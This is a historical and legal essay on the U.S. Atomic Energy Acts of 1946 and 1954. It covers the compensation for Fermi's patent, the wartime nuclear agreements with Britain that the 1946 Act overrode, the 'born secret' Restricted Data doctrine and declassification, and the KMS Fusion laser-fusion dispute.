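Boskey answered for the Commission in June 1949 and disputed nearly every point. He denied that the slow-neutron method was essential to producing fissionable material or that it was the basic process behind the bomb. He argued that the 1947 peace treaty with Italy and a later memorandum had released the United States from claims by Italian nationals, which would have excluded three of the inventors. He also said that Fermi, as a member of the Commission's General Advisory Committee, was a government employee with no right to bring a patent claim. The Justice Department found that Fermi had committed no crime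 but had a conflict of interest that also tainted his colleagues' claims. Congress soon changed the law to let committee members sue over patents. Fermi let his term expire in July 1950, partly because of the dispute, though the committee was also divided over the hydrogen bomb.

In August 1950 Giannini and the lawyer tried to force a settlement by suing for $10 million in the Court of Claims. Fermi warned that the figure would turn the public against them. Less than a month later Bruno Pontecorvo, one of the inventors, fled to the Soviet Union. He had been working at the British nuclear laboratory at Harwell and already feared for his job because he had Communist relatives. Newspapers were now also naming him in the claim against the American government. Giannini announced that he was dropping the suit, though he later went back to representing the inventors. By 1951 the inventors were willing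 to accept about a third of the sum discussed with Bush.

On 31 July 1953, the Commission announced a payment of $300,000. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reported that the payment covered the partial revocation of the patent and infringing use by the Commission and the Manhattan District. The inventors and Giannini's company were each allotted about $28,000 after tax. Pontecorvo was officially missing, so the Commission put his share in a bank account, and he never collected it.

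Turchetti blames the Commission's officials for the delay more than the Act itself. Franco Rasetti, another of the inventors, had the same impression, recalling in 1966 that Bush and the Army had been well disposed to the claim and that the civilians were "extremely unpleasant". But Rasetti was not a neutral witness, and Lavender had been stalling since 1944. The Act also contributed to the inventors' difficulties. It gave the claim to a new agency that had no procedures and no duty to honour a figure Bush had discussed, and it let that agency raise every defence an infringer could have raised. The inventors kept their property right and were eventually paid, but they did not get the particular sum Bush had promised.

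### Other claims

The Dutch company Philips held the exclusive right to exploit Fermi's process in Europe. After the 1953 settlement, it asked the Commission for about $20 million and received nothing. In Britain, its negotiations with the nuclear authority led to a partnership to sell radioisotopes. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues, who had filed their own patents on nuclear fission, also failed to obtain American compensation after a long court case. Fermi's group used part of the money they had won to pursue a claim in Canada, but a Canadian court rejected it in the early 1960s.

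*Incentives & Awards*, a government appendix from about 1976, gives the Board's record over its first three decades. The Board docketed 38 cases and decided 29 of them. Claimants appealed seven decisions to the courts, which affirmed four. The median case took three years and four months, and one lasted eighteen years. Fermi's took four years and nine months from the formal claim, not counting the years before the Commission had rules for filing one.

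The government settled four major claims, including one over the basic patents on gaseous diffusion, for less than $1 million in total, though it had spent billions of dollars on the technology involved. The appendix attributes the low total to the Board's thorough procedure. Turchetti puts the cost of all the patents for which owners filed claims at $700,000 and regards these as bargain prices. He counts only two sets of patents that earned compensation, Fermi's and the plutonium patents of Segrè and his Berkeley colleagues, so his tally does not match the government's.

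Turchetti compares the $700,000 with American nuclear sales abroad, which he puts at no less than $20 billion over the decade after 1953. The inventors received a few thousandths of one per cent of that, whereas pre-war contracts had given inventors at least 5 per cent. The comparison makes the payments look worse than they were, because Fermi's patent expired in 1957 and the sales depended on extensive government-funded engineering. Even so, the owners of some of the most valuable patents of the century received very little, and companies such as General Electric could then use the inventions under licence from the Commission.

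### Narrower revocation after 1954

By 1954 Congress was less afraid that private inventors would develop atomic weapons, and in the new Act it limited revocation to weapons patents. Inventors could again patent methods of producing plutonium or enriching uranium. Congress also dropped the clause that had exempted nuclear research from patent rights. Anyone whose application had failed under the old rules had a year to revive it, but could not use the resulting patent to make a claim against the government.

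Compulsory licensing also became harder, because the Commission now had to give the patent owner a chance to be heard and the invention had to be of "primary importance" to the field. At first the rule applied only to patents sought before September 1959, but Congress later extended it.

Other provisions became stricter. Inventors now had ninety days to report any invention useful in atomic energy, where previously they had to report only those for fissionable material and weapons. Inventions made under a contract with the Commission belonged to the Commission unless it waived its claim, even if it had spent no money on them. An inventor could also lose a patent because someone in the government's secret programme had known of the same invention earlier, even though the inventor had no way of finding this out.

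Congress kept the Patent Compensation Board and its discretionary awards, and *42 USC 2187* still provides for them. It also let the Commission reward especially meritorious contributions to atomic energy, a power the Commission used in 1954 to create the Enrico Fermi Award. According to *Incentives & Awards*, this prize and a later one named after the physicist Ernest Lawrence became the Commission's main effort to reward inventors.

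The 1954 Act also raised the immediate payment to an owner who rejects the Commission's price from 50 to 75 per cent of that price. If the Commission valued the property at $200,000, he would receive $150,000 while he sued. A court that found the property worth $500,000 would add $350,000, and one that found it worth $150,000 would add nothing. His final total would be the same as under the old rule, but he could better afford to wait for it.

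The 75 per cent rule covers materials and plants that the government takes. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, it also covers a patent application if the government passes Restricted Data based on it to another country. Congress did not extend the rule to patents revoked because of their use in weapons. Owners of those patents must apply for compensation through the Board's procedure and can appeal the result to a federal court of appeals. They can no longer take half the money and sue for the rest, as they could in 1946.

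## The wartime agreements with Britain that the Act overrode

President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill twice agreed in secret during the war that their countries would work together on atomic energy. Britain mainly expected information in return for its help, and the agreements gave it no American plant, ore or patent that Congress could take and pay for. In August 1946 Congress made it illegal for American officials to share most of the information Britain wanted.

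### Quebec and Hyde Park

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. It refers to the bomb project by its British code name, Tube Alloys. According to the preamble, the project was joint because building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources, and most of the expense had therefore fallen on the United States. The two leaders agreed that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or give third parties information about the project without the other's consent.

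The agreement provided for freer sharing of scientific research than of information about large plants. Researchers in the two countries who worked on the same part of the project were to have "full and effective interchange". For the design, construction and operation of large plants, a Combined Policy Committee in Washington had to approve each arrangement, based on whether sharing would help to finish the project as early as possible. The committee, made up of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, was also supposed to settle any dispute about what the agreement meant.

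Churchill conceded to the President the right to set the terms on which Britain would share in any industrial benefits after the war, and disclaimed any interest beyond what the President considered fair. He defended this clause in a parliamentary debate in April 1954, saying he had been sure that the United States would never find it worthwhile to keep a monopoly of commercial atomic energy (Hansard, 1954).

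The Quebec text contains little about peacetime cooperation. Roosevelt and Churchill addressed that in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, where they both initialled a short record of their conversation. It provided that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. The typed date is 18 September, but a note in the margin of the British copy corrects it to the 19th.

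Very few people knew about either document. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park text. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one, and Churchill enclosed a photograph of it that an officer had flown out (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*). Churchill and his successor, Clement Attlee, agreed in the Commons in 1954 that Churchill's War Cabinet had heard only that there was some agreement with the Americans (Hansard for 13 April).

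The wartime governments nevertheless acted on the Quebec terms. In July 1945, the British consented through the Combined Policy Committee to the use of the bomb against Japan.

### Cooperation breaks down before the Act

In November 1945 President Truman, Attlee and the Canadian Prime Minister, Mackenzie King, signed a one-page memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" among the three countries. They asked the Combined Policy Committee to work out the details. This effort failed over the following months, as Arneson describes in a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

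One obstacle was Article 102 of the new United Nations Charter, which requires member states to register their international agreements with the UN for publication. The American members of the committee worried that publishing a new atomic pact would damage the UN talks on international control of the bomb. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The Americans were reluctant to help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

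In April 1946 the British proposed recording the terms of cooperation in the committee's minutes. The Americans replied that this would still change the Quebec arrangement and have to be reported to the UN. Negotiations in the committee then ended. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists that year's documents, including a committee meeting on 15 April and a telegram from Attlee to Truman that arrived the next day.

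Attlee argued that Britain had given up its domestic atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. He also complained that the Americans cooperated much more readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them most, than on information, which would most benefit Britain. Truman answered that he had never understood the November memorandum to require the United States to help Britain design, build and run a plutonium plant. He took "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science.

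Attlee also asked King to support the British interpretation of the memorandum, and King declined. The Canadian embassy instead sent a letter pointing out that Canada had given the Americans full information on its own work, and that an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River laboratory. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, saw the letter as a way for the Canadians to avoid giving any interpretation of their own.

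British politicians later blamed the Act for the breakdown in cooperation. Attlee told the Commons in 1954 that the Truman administration had been fully prepared to keep the agreements until the Senate stopped it. His own telegram of protest to Truman contradicts this. *CONTROL OF ATOMIC WEAPONS*, a 1956 newspaper report in Papers Past, quotes the telegram, in which he said he was surprised that the American government would not make a new agreement, proceed on the basis of the old ones, or even let cooperation continue informally by administrative action. The administration had therefore stopped giving Britain the help it wanted before Congress passed the Act.

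### Sections 8 and 10

According to a chapter by Brown published by Harvard's Belfer Center, the McMahon bill at first offered some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries. The final text was much more restrictive. In section 10(a)(1), Congress directed that "there shall be no exchange of information with other nations" on the industrial use of atomic energy. The ban would last until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards against destructive uses existed.

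Section 10(a)(1) mentions only industrial uses. Most military information fell under the rules on Restricted Data, which carried criminal penalties and made no exception for allies. An American official who sent London the drawings of a Hanford reactor to help Britain build one could have faced up to twenty years in prison for acting "with intent to secure an advantage to any foreign nation", even if he had no wish to harm the United States. Congress also barred the Commission from supplying fissionable material to any foreign government or licensing one to use atomic energy.

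Under section 8, an international agreement would prevail over conflicting parts of the Act only if the Senate had approved it as a treaty or Congress had approved it, and only if it was made after the Act became law. The Commission had to give "maximum effect" to the policies of any such agreement. The Quebec and Hyde Park agreements met neither condition, since both were older than the Act and had never gone to Congress.

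The Quebec Agreement would have fallen outside section 8 even if the Senate had approved it in 1943, because it predated the Act. Congress exempted prospectors' existing mining claims but made no similar exemption for existing promises to other governments.

After August 1946, Truman could have asked Congress to approve a new agreement with Britain, and an approved agreement would have overridden the ban on industrial exchange. But he would have had to persuade a Congress that had just voted for the ban.

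### What Congress knew

Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, said his committee had not known about the wartime agreements. Churchill showed him the Quebec text at the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952, according to Hansard for 14 April 1954. Churchill later told the Commons that McMahon immediately responded, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act."

Churchill is the only source for this remark, and he was then trying to show that he was not to blame for Britain's position. But a few weeks after their meeting, McMahon said publicly that "due to a series of unfortunate circumstances" nobody had disclosed the nature of the agreements to him and his colleagues on the Senate's special committee when they framed the law. His statement is good evidence about the eleven senators who wrote most of the Act, but it does not rule out that some other member of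 Congress had heard of the agreements in 1946.

It is less clear that the senators would have written a different law if they had known. By the end of 1947, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had learned of the Quebec terms, and at least two of them, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were "very disturbed" that the United States needed British consent to use the bomb. The record attached to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) shows that they pressed the State Department to get rid of the clause. Earlier disclosure might have gained Britain an exemption, or started a campaign against the whole agreement a year sooner.

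In 1954, British politicians argued about who should have told Congress about the agreement. Churchill thought Attlee should have insisted that the Americans consider it before they passed the Act. Attlee replied that he had no reason to suspect that the Truman administration had kept it from McMahon, and that any blame belonged to the administration. His colleague Herbert Morrison asked whether Attlee should have broken faith by publishing a secret agreement without the Americans' consent.

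Attlee had the stronger argument in this exchange. The American government was responsible for telling Congress about its commitments, and a public British appeal to the Senate could easily have backfired. Churchill himself had asked Truman in 1951 for permission to publish the agreement, and had given way when Truman objected.

### Uranium and the 1948 agreement

Uranium ore continued to reach the United States after the Act stopped the flow of information to Britain. The two countries bought the ore together through a joint agency they had set up in 1944, and much of it came from the Belgian Congo. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, they split new supplies equally. Britain had no large reactors running yet, so ore piled up there while the American programme ran short.

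This gave Britain something to bargain with. In late 1947, after consulting the Joint Committee, the State Department reopened talks to obtain more uranium and end the wartime agreements. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, a draft of his testimony to the committee, put the British stockpile at about 3,200 tons. The British negotiators had instructions not to give up any of it, but they went home halfway through the talks to consult their superiors and came back ready to agree.

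The governments recorded the resulting *modus vivendi*, a temporary working arrangement dated 7 January 1948, in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee. The United States would receive all the Congo's production for two years, along with 250 tons already on the way to Britain, and most of Britain's idle stock would leave the country. Britain gave up its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. In return, the two countries and Canada would exchange information in agreed areas, as far as their laws allowed.

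There were nine such areas at first. Lovett planned to tell the committee that the arrangement on information was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the Americans stood to learn more than they shared. Arneson later conceded that the United States had been more restrictive in practice than Britain wanted, and gave the 1946 Act as the reason.

Section 8 did not let the *modus vivendi* override the Act either, because Congress had not approved it. Lovett's lawyers had told him that such an agreement did not need Senate approval, which made it quick to conclude, but Britain got only what the Act already permitted. The British had expected this limit. In 1947 one of their diplomats, Roger Makins, had suggested that the Americans offer full cooperation "subject to the limitations of existing legislation", according to a U.S. State Department record of the conversation.

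Members of Congress did know about this agreement. According to Lovett's notes for the meeting, he could read the text aloud or pass it around, but he hoped not to have to give each member a copy.

### A promise that lasted one day

Attlee tried to recover part of the consent clause in December 1950, when he flew to Washington during the Korean War. On 7 December Truman told him that the two governments had always been partners on the bomb and that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better.

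Truman's advisers had already recommended that he make no commitment restricting American action. The next day he left the meeting to work out new wording with them, and Attlee accepted it for the joint communiqué. The new wording expressed only the President's desire to keep the Prime Minister informed.

When officials compared their minutes afterwards, the British version included Truman's original promise. The Americans asked them to delete it, saying that the President had corrected himself. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files. Congress did not cause this promise to fail, since no statute prevented Truman from consulting Britain.

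### Britain builds its own bomb

Britain began contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945. Brown writes that by January 1947 the Act had, in the American view, replaced all the wartime agreements. That month Attlee and a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb, and Britain tested it off the Australian coast in October 1952.

Churchill returned to office in 1951 and kept trying to change American law. He planned a history of the two countries' atomic cooperation to persuade Congress to relax the Act, according to the University of Toronto Libraries' online exhibit *December 1953-January 1954*. The Canadian government objected that his account sounded too much like a story about only two countries. In April 1954 he published the Quebec Agreement with President Eisenhower's consent. At the time, Britain and the United States exchanged information on a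 limited range of civil subjects and had no agreement to share the design or production of weapons.

Full military cooperation became possible only in 1958, when Congress amended the law to allow it with allies that had made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain qualified because it had built its own bombs, at considerable expense and without the help it believed the United States owed it. The two governments signed a mutual defence agreement in July 1958.

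### Whether the Act broke a promise

There is a good case that the Act overrode the wartime agreements with Britain. Both heads of government had signed them, and Britain had contributed scientists and held back its own programme partly because of them. The Hyde Park text allowed collaboration to end only by joint agreement, and the two countries did not formally end the Quebec Agreement until January 1948. For the seventeen months before that, American law forbade much of what Roosevelt had promised. Both governments also came to list the Quebec Agreement among their treaties and international agreements. The British record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists it as in force from the day it was signed, and the U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom governing collaboration* refers to the American treaty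 series.

The argument that the agreements did not bind Congress is that Roosevelt had no power to promise what it would do. He had made an executive agreement, which a president concludes on his own authority, and had not told the legislators it was later supposed to restrain. Lovett called the wartime agreements "mysterious under-cover arrangements of no definable status". Churchill said in 1954 that the Quebec Agreement had been too secret for the question of ratification to arise, though he still considered it "solemn, formal, and official".

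American courts generally apply a later statute over an earlier treaty when the two conflict, so Congress could have overridden the wartime agreements with Britain even if they had been a published treaty. Because the agreements were secret, Congress overrode them without knowing it. But a country usually cannot escape its obligations to another country by changing its own law, so the United States could have been in breach towards Britain even though Congress acted within its rights.

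It is harder to establish exactly what the Act breached. The Quebec Agreement left the sharing of plant designs to a committee and tied that sharing to finishing the wartime project. The Hyde Park text promised full collaboration without specifying what that meant for a British plutonium reactor. Britain's strongest complaint was against the Truman administration, which knew of the agreements, had already refused to carry them out as Britain understood them, and let Congress legislate without seeing them. The Act then prevented the administration from reversing its refusal.

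Britain had no legal remedy under the Act. Congress promised just compensation to people who lost plutonium, ore or patents, but nothing to a government that lost access to information. Section 13 covered property and interests in property, and a promise of future cooperation was hard to describe as either. Even if Britain could have sued, a court would have struggled to put a price on designs that the Americans had never handed over. The Combined Policy Committee, the only body set up to settle disputes under the Quebec Agreement, had sent this dispute back to the governments in April 1946.

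## Restricted Data: information secret from the moment it exists

The 1946 Act's rules on information applied even to people who owned nothing nuclear and had no dealings with the government. In section 10(b)(1), Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and its use to produce power. It excluded only data that the Commission judged could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

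The Act's definition covered data on the three subjects even if it was unimportant or easy to obtain. The temperature of the cooling water at Hanford concerned the production of fissionable material, as did the design of the reactors. Basic physics was not one of those subjects, but it often overlapped with them. To design a reactor, for example, an engineer needs to know how readily a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, which is a fact of basic physics.

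The exception allowing release was narrow. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, the five-member Commission had to approve any release of data. Its second director of classification found it hard to conclude that a release would do no harm, because almost any technical fact might save a foreign laboratory some work.

Most other government secrets begin with an official's decision. Under the executive orders on classification, information about a new radar becomes secret when an authorized official determines that it meets the order's criteria. The orders apply to information that the government owns or controls, so a firm that designs a radar at its own expense can generally describe it to anyone until the government takes an interest.

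Congress reversed this default for nuclear information. If officials did nothing, people could talk about the radar, but a reactor design remained Restricted Data. Because Congress had already made the data secret, officials had to weigh the danger to national security only when they considered releasing it, as *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out.

### How officials arrived at "born secret"

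The phrases "born secret" and "born classified" are interpretations of the Act. Congress did not describe Restricted Data as "classified", but it did provide for declassifying the data. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* infers from this that the data must count as classified beforehand.

Data on the three subjects are "born secret" because all such data are Restricted Data unless the Commission decides otherwise. The Commission cannot have made that decision about a fact that nobody has discovered yet, so a newly discovered fact must start out as Restricted Data, whoever discovers it.

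A clause in the 1954 Act supports this interpretation. It required the Commission to remove from Restricted Data certain information about other countries' nuclear programmes that the Director of Central Intelligence needed. This makes sense only if such information was already Restricted Data, even though no American had produced it. But Congress wrote the clause eight years after the original definition, so it is weaker evidence of what legislators meant in 1946.

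Government lawyers defended the interpretation in 1979, when they sued to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. In briefs quoted in *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), they argued that Congress wanted to keep sensitive information from getting out before the government "had the opportunity to assess its importance". They also thought the rule unsurprising in a law that made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly.

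The monopoly could also support a narrower interpretation. In 1946 nearly all American nuclear data came from government laboratories and plants, so Congress may have written "all data" without thinking about discoveries made elsewhere. But the government has the better argument on the wording alone, because Congress made no exception for private work.

Officials have not always applied the rule literally. From the late 1960s, the Commission let researchers work openly on new ways of separating isotopes until a method showed "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* jokingly describes this information as becoming secret at "adolescence" rather than at birth. Officials also have some discretion because they must decide whether a particular fact fits the definition. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer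 for a government contractor, said the words "born classified" gave people in his profession "unanswerable authority".

### What the Act punished

Telling somebody a piece of Restricted Data was not automatically a crime. For most people it depended on what they intended, or had reason to believe, would happen to the data. The U.S. Congress set these maximum penalties in 1954:

| Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
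|---|---|---|
| Disclosing Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it; otherwise twenty years and $20,000 |
| Disclosing Restricted Data | Reason to believe that somebody will use the data for either purpose | Ten years and $10,000 |
| Acquiring Restricted Data, or tampering with certain records of it | The same intent as in the first row | The same as in the first row |
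| Disclosure by a current or former official, soldier, contractor, licensee or employee of one | Knowing or having reason to believe that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | A $2,500 fine |

The first three rows largely repeat the 1946 Act, although in 1946 a death sentence required intent to injure the United States. The last row is an exception to the rule on harmful intent, because people can break it without expecting any harm. It applies only to those who have worked for the government or under its contracts and licences. The version in force by 1976, which Goodale quotes, no longer included the death penalty for disclosure.

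"Reason to believe" is the hardest of these standards to apply to an ordinary scientist. The person must have reason to believe that somebody *will* use the data to harm the United States or benefit another country, whereas the similar offence in the Espionage Act requires only reason to believe that the information *could* be used that way. But the other country does not have to be an enemy. A chemist who published a better method of purifying plutonium would surely expect British and French chemists to read it and benefit. Goodale thought prosecutors might not find the standard difficult to meet.

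He also doubted that the offence covered publication. The Act made it a crime to communicate, transmit or disclose the data, but did not mention publishing. Parts of the Espionage Act listed publishing separately from communicating, and in 1971 a federal judge relied on that difference when he refused to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Goodale, an executive at the Times, thought the same argument should work for the Atomic Energy Act. The argument is reasonable for "communicate" but less convincing for "disclose", since printing a secret in a magazine would seem to disclose it.

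Congress allowed prosecution of the three more serious offences only at the Attorney General's express direction. But if the Commission believed that somebody was about to violate the Act, the Attorney General could ask a court to forbid it in advance.

### A physicist working from published papers

Suppose that in 1955 a university physicist who has never worked for the government reads published papers on plutonium. She uses their measurements to calculate how much plutonium a certain type of bomb would need.

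Under the born-secret interpretation, her answer is Restricted Data as soon as she works it out, even though she used no secret information. Anyone may use the measurements she started from if the Commission has declassified them.

She broke no law by making the calculation. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that someone in her position might not be allowed to possess her own results, because she has no security clearance. But none of the offences in the table covers an outsider who merely has the data, so she can probably keep her notebook in her desk without committing a crime.

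She could also ask a colleague to check her arithmetic, unless she had reason to believe he would use it to help a foreign country. But if she had once worked for a Commission contractor, she could be fined up to $2,500 for the same conversation, provided she had reason to believe that the answer was Restricted Data and that he was not authorized to receive it.

If she sent the answer to a foreign embassy to help that country build a bomb, she would risk the heaviest penalties. Publishing it in a journal would be a harder case. A prosecutor would argue that foreign weapons designers read American journals. She could respond that those designers had the same papers and could do the calculation themselves, so she had given them little advantage. She could ask the Commission before publishing, but if it told her that the answer was secret, it might also confirm that the answer was correct.

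### The dispute over scientific speech

Even two of the Act's drafters, Newman and Miller, disliked its information rules. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* quotes a passage from their 1948 book that compares the country to a tribe afraid that enemies will steal or copy the image of its war god. The tribe walls the image into a temple, carefully chooses and purifies the attendants, and forbids them to look at the whole image or speak of what they have seen. Scientists with security clearances were in much the same position, because they were allowed to know only about their own part of the work.

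Leading scientists had objected to long-term secrecy before Congress passed the Act. In November 1945, Groves asked the physicist Richard Tolman to draft a policy for releasing the Manhattan Project's information. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer, did not believe that concealing scientific information could make the country safer in the long run. They thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would "weaken us disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

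According to Quist, the project's four senior reviewers told Groves in August 1946, a few weeks after Truman signed the Act, that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to do so for even a year or two was not good for the country.

Goodale later objected more broadly that every invention combines facts already public, so a rule that makes a new combination secret lets the government intrude on thinking itself.

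The Commission defended its controls in a 1949 report to Congress. It argued that it had to withhold information that hostile countries could use against the United States, but had to weigh this against the needs of scientists and industry, who relied on information to make progress, and of the public, who needed it to judge such a large government programme. In 1950 the Commission explained that it kept weapons information secret and left basic science free unless it was directly related to weapons. Industrial exchanges with other countries remained banned. The Commission decided the remaining cases by asking whether a release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's.

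The graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940, and that German scientists got wrong, supports the Commission's side because it shows that keeping a physical fact secret for only a few years can matter a great deal. But the physicists chose to withhold particular results because they understood how important those results were, while Congress restricted all data on three subjects with no time limit.

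### Releasing the data

Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification, because it revealed that an atomic bomb worked, and the bombing of Nagasaki as the second, because it revealed that a bomb could use plutonium. The third was the Smyth Report, an official history of the project that the government published in August 1945. One test its author used for including a fact was whether fifteen competent scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

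The Army began reviewing documents for release in 1946, and the Commission took over its system. An independent expert and the head of the organization responsible for a document each examined it, and a declassification officer made the final decision. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000.

From 1948, the Commission also let the directors of its contractors' laboratories publish reports in fields unlikely to produce Restricted Data. By 1949, more than half of its laboratories' papers were published this way, without a formal declassification review. Basic research was therefore freer in practice than the definition of Restricted Data suggests. The Energy Department later stated that the government had declassified all of its basic nuclear science by 1953.

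The Commission sometimes kept information secret for reasons unrelated to the Act's test of common defence and security. Quist describes how officials refused in 1947 and 1948 to declassify documents about the Manhattan Project's radiation experiments on people, for reasons that included public relations and the risk of lawsuits.

### More access after 1954

The 1954 Act kept almost the same definition of Restricted Data but made the data easier to release. The Commission could now declassify anything publishable "without undue risk". Under the old test, it might have had to withhold a reactor design that would help a foreign power slightly, but now it could accept a small risk for a large benefit to American industry. Congress also told the Commission to review the data continuously for possible release, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information.

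Companies that wanted to build reactors needed information that was still secret. The new Act did not expressly provide for sharing it with them for commercial purposes, so in April 1955 the Commission used its administrative powers to create access permits. Permit holders could use Restricted Data on civil applications of atomic energy in their own businesses. For less sensitive data, the Commission also introduced a limited security clearance that required a simpler background check than full clearance.

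Meanwhile, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports that might help the new industry. By February 1956, the Commission had declassified 10,916 of them and moved another 8,574 to a lower level of secrecy. According to the Energy Department, the Commission had declassified all its information on civilian nuclear power by 1959.

Congress also let the Commission and the Defense Department move data about the military use of weapons into a separate category. Officials later named it Formerly Restricted Data, which is misleading because the information is still secret. Soldiers can see it with ordinary military clearances and don't need the special clearance for Restricted Data. An officer planning how to use a nuclear weapon could therefore get the information he needed without learning how to build one.

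### Mistakes and proposed reforms

Faster declassification led to mistakes. In early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents at Los Alamos in 33 days, or roughly 470 per person per day. They declassified 234,315 of them. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, later found that 6 per cent of the documents declassified there that year should have stayed secret. In 1978 a visitor found one of these wrongly declassified documents in the open section of the laboratory's library, and it reportedly contained significant information on weapon design.

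The Energy Department could restore secrecy to a document released by mistake, but officials understood the Act to bar them from reclassifying data they had deliberately declassified. This became a greater concern after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In 1981 Congress let the department restrict some declassified weapons information, without reclassifying it, if releasing it would significantly increase the risk of illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage.

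The department's own reviewers also came to doubt the original rule. A study that began in 1990 recommended that Congress remove privately generated information from Restricted Data. In 1997 another review recommended abandoning "born classified" altogether and letting the Secretary of Energy decide which information to restrict.

The department could not change the Act, but in 1998 it issued a regulation that moved in this direction. The regulation required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally and in writing before the department could treat privately generated information as Restricted Data. The department also told its officials not to classify information when there was significant doubt about the need for secrecy. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* questions whether they could lawfully follow that instruction, since Congress had already defined all data on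 the three subjects as Restricted Data.

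## Private researchers whose own work became secret

In the 1950s nearly every company that handled Restricted Data had accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy rules by signing a contract or access agreement. The Commission therefore seldom had to ask whether it could control researchers who had no such agreement. In July 1947 the Attorney General had told the Commission that Congress seemed to want the rules to cover nuclear research "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". But he conceded that applying them to private work raised difficulties, and suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to the Act. The Commission forwarded his letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which took no action. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, recounts this in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's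 Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

Wilson notes that from the 1960s, companies hoping to profit from uranium centrifuges and laser fusion encountered some of the government's most closely guarded secrets. Of these companies, KMS Fusion of Ann Arbor, Michigan, most resembled a modern private research laboratory.

### The Commission stops KMS

KMS wanted to generate power by firing lasers at tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel. The idea came from Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who had consulted for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. In 1968 the Commission sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union, and he came back eager to study lasers.

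Brueckner made his first calculations with government money, so the research that KMS took over was not wholly private in origin. Accounts differ on which agency paid. In Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), Brueckner remembered a grant from the Commission. According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a lecture by Wellerstein, the Commission showed no interest and the Defense Department paid.

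Brueckner found a backer in Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a University of Michigan professor who had founded KMS Industries. According to Scienceline, the two men told the government in October 1969 what they were working on, and officials ordered them to stop immediately. The officials thought the idea was too close to the design of the hydrogen bomb and suspected Brueckner of trying to profit from what he had learned as a government consultant. When he and Siegel persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail.

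Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had been working secretly on laser fusion since about 1960, and a physicist at Los Alamos accused Brueckner of stealing the idea. Brueckner told Wellerstein that he had not known of this work, but he accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb had probably influenced his early designs. This made his case harder than a complete outsider's, because nobody could cleanly separate what he had invented from what he had learned under a security clearance.

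### Contract terms for a company that received no money

Brueckner also went to see the Commission's director of classification, who advised him to apply for patents to protect his position. He did so, and he and Siegel took their case to the Commission itself. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, eventually agreed to let KMS begin work.

By May 1971 KMS was working under a "no-fund contract", under which the government pays nothing but the company takes on obligations like those of any other contractor. An internal Atomic Energy Commission paper (1971) described KMS as apparently content with the terms. The arrangement helped the Commission legally, because its power over purely private research was doubtful, whereas a company that had signed a contract could hardly object to its enforcement. But KMS did not consent entirely freely, since without the contract it could not expect the Commission to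 let it work.

The Commission may also have restricted whom KMS could hire. Wellerstein gathered from Brueckner's papers that staff had to be American citizens and must not have worked on earlier military laser projects, though Brueckner did not remember this. The second condition would have excluded some of the most experienced people in the country. KMS still attracted far more applicants than it could hire, and employed about forty scientists.

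According to LastTechAge's *KMS Fusion* (2015), a memoir by a physicist who joined KMS in the 1980s, officials tried to confiscate the company's original notes before he arrived and denied it access to the government's own laser-fusion research. He heard this from older colleagues. If they were right, KMS had a contractor's duties without the access to secrets that contractors usually received in return.

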